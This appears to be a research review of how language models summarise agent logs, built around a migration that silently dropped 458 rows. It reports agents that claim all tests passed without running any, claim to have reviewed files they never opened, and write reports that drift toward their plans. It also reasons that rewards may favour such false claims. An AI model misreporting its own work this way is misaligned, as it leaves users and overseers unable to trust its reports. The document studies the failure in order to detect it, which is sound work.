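The passing tests are near the end of the log and full of words about the outcome. If a summary includes them, the reason could be recency, the word "passed" or a sound judgment that test results matter. These reasons are likely to be hard to separate in other logs too, since agents tend to check their work last. The start of a log contains the instruction that defines the goal, so a summary could draw mostly on the two ends of a log even if the model had no positional bias.

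The outage is easier to interpret because it comes a fifth of the way through the log, away from both ends. Its inclusion in the summary therefore suggests that salience played a part.

Position may also have influenced the document studies. Abstracts usually introduce their topic before giving any statistics, and Trienes and colleagues didn't reorder the texts. The models could therefore have given statistical results low priority partly because they favored early content. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a news article through their chains that named the city in its first sentence and gave survey percentages in its fourth paragraph. The city's name was always kept, while the percentages were soon dropped. But the first sentence also gave the project's two-year duration, which was dropped quickly too, so position can't explain the whole pattern.

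Alessa and colleagues tried to measure primacy directly. They divided each source into three equal parts and turned each part and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. A summary counts as biased if:

similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05

By this measure, 5.94 percent of summaries were biased toward the beginning. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 7.6 percent on reviews and 6.1 percent on interviews. The corresponding rates were 7.4 and 5.1 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, 7.0 and 4.0 percent for Llama 3 8B, and 5.4 and 4.9 percent for Phi-3.

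These figures may not measure positional bias. The average similarities for the three parts were very close, at 0.848, 0.826 and 0.825 for GPT-3.5 on reviews. The opening of a review may simply resemble a summary more, because it often names the product and gives an overall opinion. The score also doesn't count summaries that are closer to the middle by the same margin, so it can't show how many of the biased cases are due to chance.

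One of their attempted remedies makes the score look even less reliable. The remedy was to summarize the beginning, middle and end separately and give each about a third of the space. This should have reduced any preference for the beginning, but on reviews the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent. Embedding similarity, like ROUGE-L, is also not very sensitive to a single missing fact such as the row count.

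## How anomalies are smoothed into the expected story

A summary can mention step 140 of the migration log and still hide what went wrong there. Most copy commands that exit without an error have copied everything, so a model may describe the short copy as an ordinary one. This is smoothing, the conversion of an irregular record into a regular one. It can happen by at least four routes, which these variations on the migration log illustrate:

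| Route | In the log | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge overrides the text | 9,412 of 9,870 rows copied | "The agent copied all 9,870 rows." |
| A generalization swallows the exception | 39 of 40 tables copied in full | "The agent copied the tables." |
| A qualification disappears | "The copy appears to be complete." | "The copy is complete." |
| A missing step goes unnoticed | No comparison of row counts | "The agent verified the data." |

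The experiments on these routes mostly use news articles, research abstracts, medical notes, poems and code changes, and none tests summaries of agent logs.

### One odd line against a strong expectation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model could read the row count and still report success. Suppose one in 20 migrations like this fails, so the odds of failure are 1 to 19 before anyone reads the log. Suppose also that the line "9,412 of 9,870" is 100 times as likely to appear in a failed migration as in a successful one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

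odds of failure = 1/19 × 100 = 100/19

A log line that multiplies the odds of failure by 100 raises them from 1/19 to 100/19, a probability of about 84 percent. If the model underweights the line and multiplies the odds by only 10, the square root of 100, they rise to 10/19. The probability of failure is then about 34 percent, and a summary that reports the more likely outcome reports success.

The general formula raises the evidence to a weight w:

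odds after reading = odds before reading × (strength of evidence)^w

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, 0 ignores the evidence and 1/2 gives the square root. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses a similar weight to model how people revise their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. Language models may not calculate anything like this, but the formula shows how weak attention to a line could combine with a strong expectation:

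| Chance of failure before reading | After reading, full weight | After reading, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% |

The low weight and the strong expectation produce a report of success here only in combination. With a 5 percent starting chance of failure, the report changes to success once the weight drops below about 0.64.

The closest experimental evidence for this combination comes from question answering. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a text contradicted what models had learned in training, they relied more on their training as the input grew. The formula predicts this if a longer input reduces the weight on each passage. But a longer input also makes the passage harder to find, and the experiment didn't vary attention directly.

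### When the source contradicts what a model knows

The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) points out that results vary across question-answering studies on how often a model's training overrides a text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes part of this variation to evidence quality. In one set of experiments, researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time. In another, the contradicting passage was well written, and models changed their answers about 96 percent of the time when it was the only source. Models also almost stopped relying on their training when many passages supported the same answer. The row count has no such support because it appears in a single terse line.

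Summarization models can also prefer what they already know. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, swapped names in news articles and their reference summaries, for example replacing Daniel Radcliffe with Rupert Grint. They chose original names that a model could already guess without the article, then measured:

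drop = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | altered article)

Each term is the probability that the model gives to the correct name at the right place in the summary. For PEGASUS, an older summarization model, the drop on XSum was 0.55 when the new name was fairly plausible and 0.63 when it was implausible. On CNN/DailyMail, the drops were 0.24 and 0.30. Song and colleagues suggest that the drops are smaller on CNN/DailyMail because its summaries copy more of the article's wording. If so, a log summary that quotes the row count should be safer than one that paraphrases it.

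Training can also reduce this tendency. After Song and colleagues added altered articles to the training data, the drop on one XSum test shrank from 0.73 to 0.13. Two established methods for making summaries more factual had barely changed it.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested newer models on 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One claim agreed with what models believe and the other contradicted it. The researchers then compared how often the summaries reported the two claims faithfully:

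gap = faithful summaries of agreeing claims (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting claims (%)

A summary still counted as faithful if it reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. The gaps ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, had the largest gap and faithfully summarized 66.7 percent of the conflicting documents. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

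These figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary log. Many of the documents contained health misinformation or social prejudice, which developers train models to resist. The effect of the topic is clear in two further tests, where 19 open models either answered a question about the document or chose whether it supported a statement. Their average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Content | Answering a question | Choosing a label |
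|---|---|---|
| Safety and social topics | 30.6 | 33.0 |
| Plain facts and mathematics | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Subjective or unsettled questions | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The overall gap also combines failures a reader would notice, such as refusals, with ones a reader wouldn't, such as silent reversals of a claim. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim in 46.9 percent after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, up from 6.2 percent before.

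A model has no stored belief about how many orders this company has, so the row count is more like the unsettled questions than the plain facts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) also cites evidence that models follow a text more readily when their prior is weak. The model does have a general expectation that a command that exits cleanly has worked, but none of these experiments tests that kind of expectation. The outright override in the first row of the opening table may therefore be rarer than Zahraei and colleagues' headline figures suggest.

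### Exceptions lost in generalizations

A summary can omit an anomaly without contradicting the log. "The agent copied the orders table" fairly describes what happened to 95.4 percent of the rows. But it would fit a log containing "9,870 of 9,870" as well as the real one, so the test by Karkehabadi and colleagues should flag the omission.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries broaden research findings by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. Generics drop the quantity or the group studied, as in "children like sweets", which could mean some, most or all children. Present-tense claims present a result from one sample as generally true. The third kind turns a finding into a recommendation.

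According to one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, omitting the doses, the time period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

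Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The numbers for four models' summaries of the same abstracts were much more varied:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all the prompts tested, summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original abstracts. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries by experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so shortening a text doesn't have to broaden its claims.

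These rates don't measure serious error, because they count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader conclusion, even though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. Tense also matters little in a log summary. The loss of quantities is more relevant, and the most frequent change across models and prompts was from a quantified statement to a generic one.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that leading models interpret generics, which are generalizations without a quantifier such as "some" or "all", more broadly than scientists intend. If a model does the same with an agent's progress notes, its summary could turn "copied the orders" into "copied all the orders" and hide the fact that some were missed.

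Asking models to be accurate doesn't reliably fix the problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. Zahraei and colleagues explicitly told 15 models to be faithful to the source. The median improvement was 8.8 points, but five models got worse. The instruction forbade adding knowledge or opinions, which also ruled out the disclaimers some models had used to report a claim while openly disagreeing with it. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason first widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

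In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

### Lost qualifications

Suppose the agent had written "The copy appears to be complete" after step 140. A summary that changed "appears to be" to "is" would remove the only sign that the agent hadn't checked.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls changes in how certain a claim sounds "certainty distortion". In one example, Qwen3 8B paraphrased a radiologist's tentative link between a finding and lung disease as a definite one. Most of the models tested tended to make claims more certain. When models rewrote a text repeatedly, most of the change in scientific texts came in the first rewrite, while in medical texts it accumulated over successive rewrites.

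Models remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that in summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became less frequent while formal ones became slightly more frequent. A summary of an agent's working notes could therefore drop "I think this worked" and still be full of cautious language. Counting hedges can also fail to show that a summary has broadened a claim, since many of the generalizations that Peters and Chin-Yee found still contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

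People also turn uncertain statements into certain ones when they summarize. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and recording something uncertain as certain was the third most common kind, after missing facts and outright errors. One doctor told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

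The result may look better to a reader. People in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study found the texts more polished and credible after 100 rewrites than before, although the rewritten texts conveyed facts less well.

In the migration summary, the lost qualification is that the passing tests never counted rows.

### Steps that never happened

Nobody compared the row counts of the old and new tables after the copy. No line in the log records this omission, so a summarizer has to notice that an expected check is missing.

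In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of the task. They gave 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, then a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
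|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |

The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved every task. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2 on code changes. Performance tended to be worse when fewer lines were missing, so models may have particular trouble noticing that a log lacks a single check.

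Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has nothing to attach to when text is absent. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker in each gap. With reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. This supports their explanation, but the marker also showed the model where to look. A score of only 64.9 with every gap marked suggests matching the two versions was difficult too.

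The AbsenceBench models are from 2025 or earlier, but the same weakness appears in Fox and colleagues' 2026 study of medical notes. They built pairs of notes that differed in one fact, asked a GPT model to judge each note against the transcript, and measured how often it gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of asking, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omitted ones. Two of the eight gave a similar split with a Gemini model. The GPT judges had no extended reasoning, so these results don't show the best a model could do.

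Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the sound ones. Another caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Both detection rates are still low. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems, so an independent replication would be valuable.

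The transcript in those experiments contained the missing fact, but the migration log has no record of the check, so the list has to come from knowledge of what a careful migration includes. The expectations that make the short copy look normal could help here, because they may also include a row count at the end of a migration.

*Insights Generator* (2026), a tool for analyzing agent runs, uses a similar idea. It instructs a model to imagine the text that an expected action would have produced, then search for that text. For the migration, this could be a pair of commands that count the rows in both databases. The method would still fail if the model mistook something else for the missing check. Fox and colleagues found that both of their methods failed when the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere, and "All tests passed" could cause the same failure here.

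An agent can also fill such a gap in its own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent reporting that all tests passed after a session in which no tests ran. If a summary containing an invented check replaces the agent's history during a run, the agent may never perform the real check.

### When smoothing is right

Much of what looks odd in a log doesn't matter. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes logs as noisy and unevenly informative, and finds that summarizers typically select the important evidence before they write. For example, a summary should leave out the routine Java memory cleanups that log an "Allocation Failure".

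The odds formula also supports leaving out common warnings. Suppose a warning appears in 90 percent of failed migrations and 80 percent of successful ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.125, which raises the chance from 5 percent to 5.6 percent. Listing thirty such warnings in a summary would make the short copy easier to overlook.

Even the row count might be weaker evidence than it first seems. The missing 458 orders could be canceled ones that the command skips on purpose. If such gaps are common, the line might favor failure by only 10 to 1, and 34 percent would be the correct estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies an adjustable weight to evidence whose strength a language model has estimated, since those estimates may be wrong.

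A 34 percent chance of missing orders is still worth reporting, especially when a manager could recount the rows in a minute. The summary errs by reporting only the more likely outcome, even if its estimate is sound. "The copy moved 9,412 of 9,870 rows, and the log does not explain the difference" would be accurate whether or not the gap was a mistake.

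## What agents' own reports omit and misstate

An agent's self-report can omit events in the same ways as any other summary. The agent may also describe material it never opened, and its training may have rewarded reports that sounded finished. These two problems matter less for an outside summarizer. The evidence in this section comes from agent runs, mostly coding work, not document summaries.

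### Plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9 percent of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log and the self-report. A small language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. To make text comparable with tool calls, the researchers then sorted every step, claim and call into six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and subagents) and other.

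Their first measure is omission:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906. The average report therefore referred to 9.4 percent of the actions, or about one in eleven.

Their second measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report. A model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored this list with F1:

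recoverability = 2 × correctly listed actions / (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. Only the number of actions of each type counts, so a model that lists three reads gets credit regardless of which files the agent read.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. Each claim can match at most one action, so "edited the twelve handler files" accounts for a single edit. A report with four claims about a session with 59 actions, the median numbers in this study, can match at most 6.8 percent of the actions, so its omission is at least 0.932. The actual median was 0.949. Recoverability has a similar limit. A model that listed four actions and got them all right would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.127.

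Neither measure records which actions mattered or where they appeared in the log. A report that mentions only the short copy in the migration would look as incomplete as one that mentions only a single routine read. The results therefore can't show whether self-reports have a positional bias.

Omissions in an agent's report are a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

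The researchers found false claims in reports they checked by hand. One agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run a test. Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected an existing automated build. These examples don't establish how often agents make false claims, because the model that judged whether claims had support failed its validation against human coding.

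### Do reports drift back toward the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report describes the plan when the agent did something else. They measured the overlap between two sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of action types that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in this sense:

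divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / planned steps

The repair index compares how well the report fits inside each of the other two records:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / claims − LCS(report, log) / claims

The repair index ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but its log contains read, read, write and read. Divergence is 1/3, because one of the three planned steps is missing. If the agent reports a write and an execution, both are in the plan but only the write is in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

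Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and an increase of 0.1 in divergence went with an increase of about 0.08 in repair. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports follow the log when agents keep to their plans, but shift back toward the plan when agents depart from it.

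Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan, it also shares with the log. The repair index therefore can't be positive in this group, though the researchers read its negative median as a sign that reports track execution.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit at any level of divergence. Removing the planned steps that are missing from the log can cost the report at most one match per step, so:

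repair ≤ divergence × planned steps / claims

With six planned steps and four claims, the median numbers, the index can't exceed 0.15 when divergence is 0.1, but it can reach 0.75 when divergence is 0.5. The highest possible score therefore rises with divergence, whatever the agent writes. A log that consists almost entirely of reads makes this worse, because it will match few planned steps or claims of any other type.

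When the researchers controlled for the lengths of all three sequences, 95 percent of the original slope remained, so long plans or short reports alone probably don't explain it. They also chose a repair index that divides by the length of the report, because a symmetric measure would penalize any comparison with a long log. The share of reports that "repair" the record depends heavily on this choice. With their index, 38.7 percent of sessions had positive repair, compared with 73.1 percent with the symmetric version.

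Neither check removes the plan and log that both sides of the comparison share. A shuffled test could account for this overlap by pairing each plan and log with a report of similar length from a different session and recomputing the slope. Any remaining slope would come from the arithmetic, so only the amount by which the real slope exceeded it would be evidence of drift.

Using six action types can also hide real drift. If an agent planned to edit one file, edited another and reported editing the first, the report would still score as a perfect match for the log. With four claims, the score can change only in steps of a quarter.

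Even if the drift is real, its cause is unknown. Primacy may explain it, since agents often state plans early. But the researchers pooled plans from the whole session, including steps the agent announced after it had read the code, so the result doesn't distinguish early plans from late ones.

### Reporting success without support

Omitting most actions is normal, and a reader can live with it. Claiming that an unfinished task is complete is a different failure. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call this failure completion unfaithfulness and define it with two yes-or-no judgments. The first, φ_exec, is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, φ_report, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when:

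φ_exec < φ_report

A report can be unfaithful only when φ_exec is 0 and φ_report is 1. An honest report of failure is faithful, because both values are 0. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It builds on *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the agent as a subordinate whose user sees only the final report.

By this definition, a self-report that the migration succeeded is unfaithful, because the log shows 458 orders missing. A report that the copy moved 9,412 of 9,870 rows would be faithful, even though the migration is just as incomplete.

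The definition has only two values, so it misses false details in reports on tasks that succeeded. Yang and colleagues also use SWE-chat, but they check individual claims. Of 435 sampled reports, 37.24 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They separately categorized 339 faulty claims from sessions in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded. Of these claims, 69.3 percent overstated success, though the share may differ for errors that nobody noticed.

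Many of these reports described real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In both cases, a summary of only the agent's actions would have been accurate, and the agents erred in what they inferred from those actions.

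### Reviews of unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents had read the files they said they had reviewed, which is easy to check. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of 100 code files, a review of 240 mathematical proofs and a planning exercise with 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each task and prompted agents to state the scope of their review.

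Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of a tool call, including calls by subagents (agents to which the first one delegates work). A language model then judged whether the reports on incomplete reviews disclosed the gap.

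In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent failed to open every file. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4 percent produced misleading reports: 52.8 percent claimed a full review and 27.5 percent left the gap unmentioned. The rate of missed defects differed between the groups:

| Review and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
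| Incomplete, didn't mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Some misleading reports contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. In another case, Claude Opus 5 accurately reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group of unread ones.

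Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim didn't cause the misses. The groups also contain different mixes of tasks, and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a reader who believes the false claim has less reason to look again.

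The rates may not carry over to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

### Effort, honesty or position

A lack of space doesn't explain the unread files for the eight proprietary models, because the largest task contained about 381,000 tokens and their smallest context window was 500,000. Smyth and colleagues couldn't rule out context limits for the four open-weight models. Their check covered only the input files, not the reasoning and repeated output that build up during a run.

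Positional bias can't explain the missed defects in unread files either, because these files never entered the input. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. Most of the loss therefore happened before the agent began writing its report.

Position could still help explain why agents read but didn't report 16.8 percent of defects. The researchers didn't move the defects around, so they can't measure this. When they gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself, some runs still approved it. The reports from those runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, much as outside summarizers rewrite an anomaly to fit the expected story. The model had only one file to read, so the length of the input is an unlikely cause.

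Forgetting may also explain why some agents that had read nearly all of the material claimed a full review. An agent might lose track of which files it has opened, especially if the record of its early calls is buried in a long history, and this would be a failure of recall, not honesty. But forgetting is a poor explanation for the same claim from agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, because an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 has little to remember. These agents claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly everything.

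A further experiment with six models helps to separate the effort of reading from the honesty of reporting. In half of 1,200 new runs, the agents had to share the work with subagents, and in the other half they had to work alone:

| Result | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
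| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents with subagents completed more reviews, but their reports on incomplete reviews were no more candid. The share of all runs with a misleading report still fell from 46 to about 31 percent, because fewer reviews were incomplete. The rise in the last row is hard to interpret, since the reviews that remain incomplete despite subagents may differ from the others. An agent that delegates also depends on what its subagents tell it, so it may not know that its review is incomplete.

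The unread files in OverclaimBench are closer to the row count that nobody ran in the migration than to the line "9,412 of 9,870", which was in the tool output. Saying "I verified the data" would describe a check that never happened, just as "I read all 240 proofs" described reading that hadn't been done.

### How rewards could favor false claims

Models learn to act as agents partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, a false claim can score better than an honest admission.

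Suppose a report of complete work earns 1 point, an honest report of partial work earns h, and a false claim earns nothing if the grader detects it. Doing all the work also has a cost, c, such as using up a limited budget of steps. If the grader detects false claims with probability p, the average rewards are:

| Behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Do all the work and report it | 1 − c |
| Do part of the work and claim all of it | 1 − p |
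| Do part of the work and admit it | h |

With invented values of c = 0.3, h = 0.6 and p = 0.1, the false claim earns 0.9, full work earns 0.7 and the admission earns 0.6. If the detection rate p rises to 0.5, the false claim earns 0.5 and full work becomes the best option. On an easy task where c is 0.05, full work earns more than a false claim even when p is 0.1.

Smyth and colleagues make a similar informal argument that as work gets harder or more tedious, doing it takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. This would fit Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which reports that AI systems oversell their work and stop early mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. That post is based on one person's use of the systems, not on measurements.

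Smyth and colleagues also suggest that an agent might claim to have finished work it hasn't, even if the grader never rewarded a false claim. If every training task was easy enough to finish, the agent always did what it claimed to have done. Training would never have distinguished finishing a task from saying that it was finished, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks after release.

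The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders reward false claims, they need to compare reports with the log. If training never included unfinished work, developers need to add tasks that the agent can't complete and reward it for saying so. OpenAI reported using the second remedy after its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. That is discouraging, but measuring how much the training helped would require an otherwise identical model trained without it.

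The reward explanation remains a hypothesis, because Smyth and colleagues didn't train any models to test it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also propose it in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, after studying 20,574 coding sessions for problems that developers complained about. They found 16,118 problems, of which 22.58 percent involved inaccurate self-reports. This share rose over time even as problems per user message became less frequent, as one would expect if training rewards working code more reliably than honest reports. But the share could also have risen because other problems declined faster, and the logs didn't reveal a cause for about 48 percent of the inaccurate reports.

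### The agent and the outside summarizer

A self-reporting agent should have an advantage over an outside summarizer because it made the decisions that the log records, but its context window may no longer include the early steps. An outside summarizer can receive the complete log but may lack files or instructions that the log mentions without reproducing, and neither summarizer can have the results of checks that nobody ran.

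The agent and a separate summarizer probably differ more in their incentives. The agent's report is part of what a grader scores, so claiming success can earn credit for the task. A separate summarizer gets no credit for the task, and it can report a failed run without reporting a failure of its own. It may still be biased toward a tidy story. If the log ends with the agent's final message, and that message falsely concludes "All tests pass", a summarizer with a recency bias could easily repeat the claim.

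An outside model with access to the log can catch many false claims if it has the right instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the preceding logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.7 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful when the request was one sentence long, and 87.0 percent when it had detailed guidance based on the kinds of error the researchers had found. False alarms also became less common with the guidance. The two versions also structured the task differently, so the guidance may not explain all of the improvement.

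This result shows that the logs usually contained enough evidence to expose the false claims, but an outside model might not have written better reports, since checking a specific claim is easier than deciding what to include. The checker was also newer than most of the agents whose reports it examined. Testing the effect of the model's role alone would require giving one model the same log twice, presented once as its own run and once as another agent's, and comparing the summaries.

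## Finding the decisive error in a long run

A model has to find the decisive error in a failed run before it can report it in a summary. Several research groups have tested whether models can do this by giving them the log of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. These tests use agent logs, so they are closer to the migration example than measurements on documents are. The task is easier than summarizing in one respect, because the model can tell from the question that something went wrong.

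### What counts as decisive

To the basic definition, the earliest unrepaired mistake that causes the failure, Zhang and colleagues add rules for cases that leave room for doubt:

| Situation | Step that counts |
|---|---|
| An agent corrects the error before the run ends | None, for that error |
| An instruction contains the error and the recipient carries it out | The instruction |
| The recipient departs from the instruction or adds a new error | The recipient's step |
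| A later check misses the error | The step that introduced it |

In the migration, the tests at step 298 missed the shortfall, but step 140 is still the decisive error. If a planning agent had ordered the faulty copy command at step 120, that order would be the decisive error instead.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual definition from Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs. An error is decisive if a correct action at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the rest going well, would have turned the failure into a success. Step 298 also meets this definition, because a test that counted rows could have prompted the agent to repeat the copy. Step 140 is singled out only by a further rule that the earliest such step counts. Annotators working from a finished log have to imagine the corrected run.

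### A nightly price recorded as a total

In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an early error survived several checks. A team of agents had to plan a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for one person on a $1,200 budget. The run took 223 steps.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 72 | A search returns lodging prices without stating whether they are per night |
| 73–77 | The accommodation agent records five prices as totals for two nights |
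| 83 | It recommends one of the properties, at "$317 for 2 nights" |
| 86 | The planner allocates the money left over to food and activities |
| Later | A verifier approves the budget, then rechecks the lodging after transport changes |
| Near the end | The manager corrects the food and activity budget from $357 to $257 but leaves the lodging at $317 |
| 220 | The final itinerary lists the property for both nights without a price |

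TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines these prices as nightly rates. Two nights therefore cost $634, and the flights cost $596. The total is $1,230, which is over budget even without meals.

A summary could truthfully report that the verifier approved the budget and that the manager caught a mistake in it. Both facts would reassure a reader. The final itinerary gives no lodging price, so a model that relied on the end of the log would have no price to check. Even a model that read every line might miss the error, because the search result doesn't give the unit.

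The case also shows how uncertain such labels can be. The annotated error is step 73, which recorded the price of a property that the agents didn't choose. The price they used entered the log at step 74, but exact-match scoring would mark an answer of step 74 as wrong. The official evaluator had also failed the itinerary for breaking "commonsense" requirements and never ran its budget test. The misread price is a real error, but the record doesn't establish that it caused the reported failure.

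### How often models find the step

*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs from five existing benchmarks, covering trip planning, software repair, terminal work, web use and services. The agents made all the errors themselves. The runs average 156 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error. In 28.4 percent of runs, more than 100 steps follow it, so a summarizer often has a lot of later activity to describe.

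The researchers tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full collection, and with other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a fixed sample of 200 runs. These are the percentages of runs in which each method found the decisive step:

| Method | DeepSeek, exact step | DeepSeek, within five steps | GPT-5.6 Sol, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
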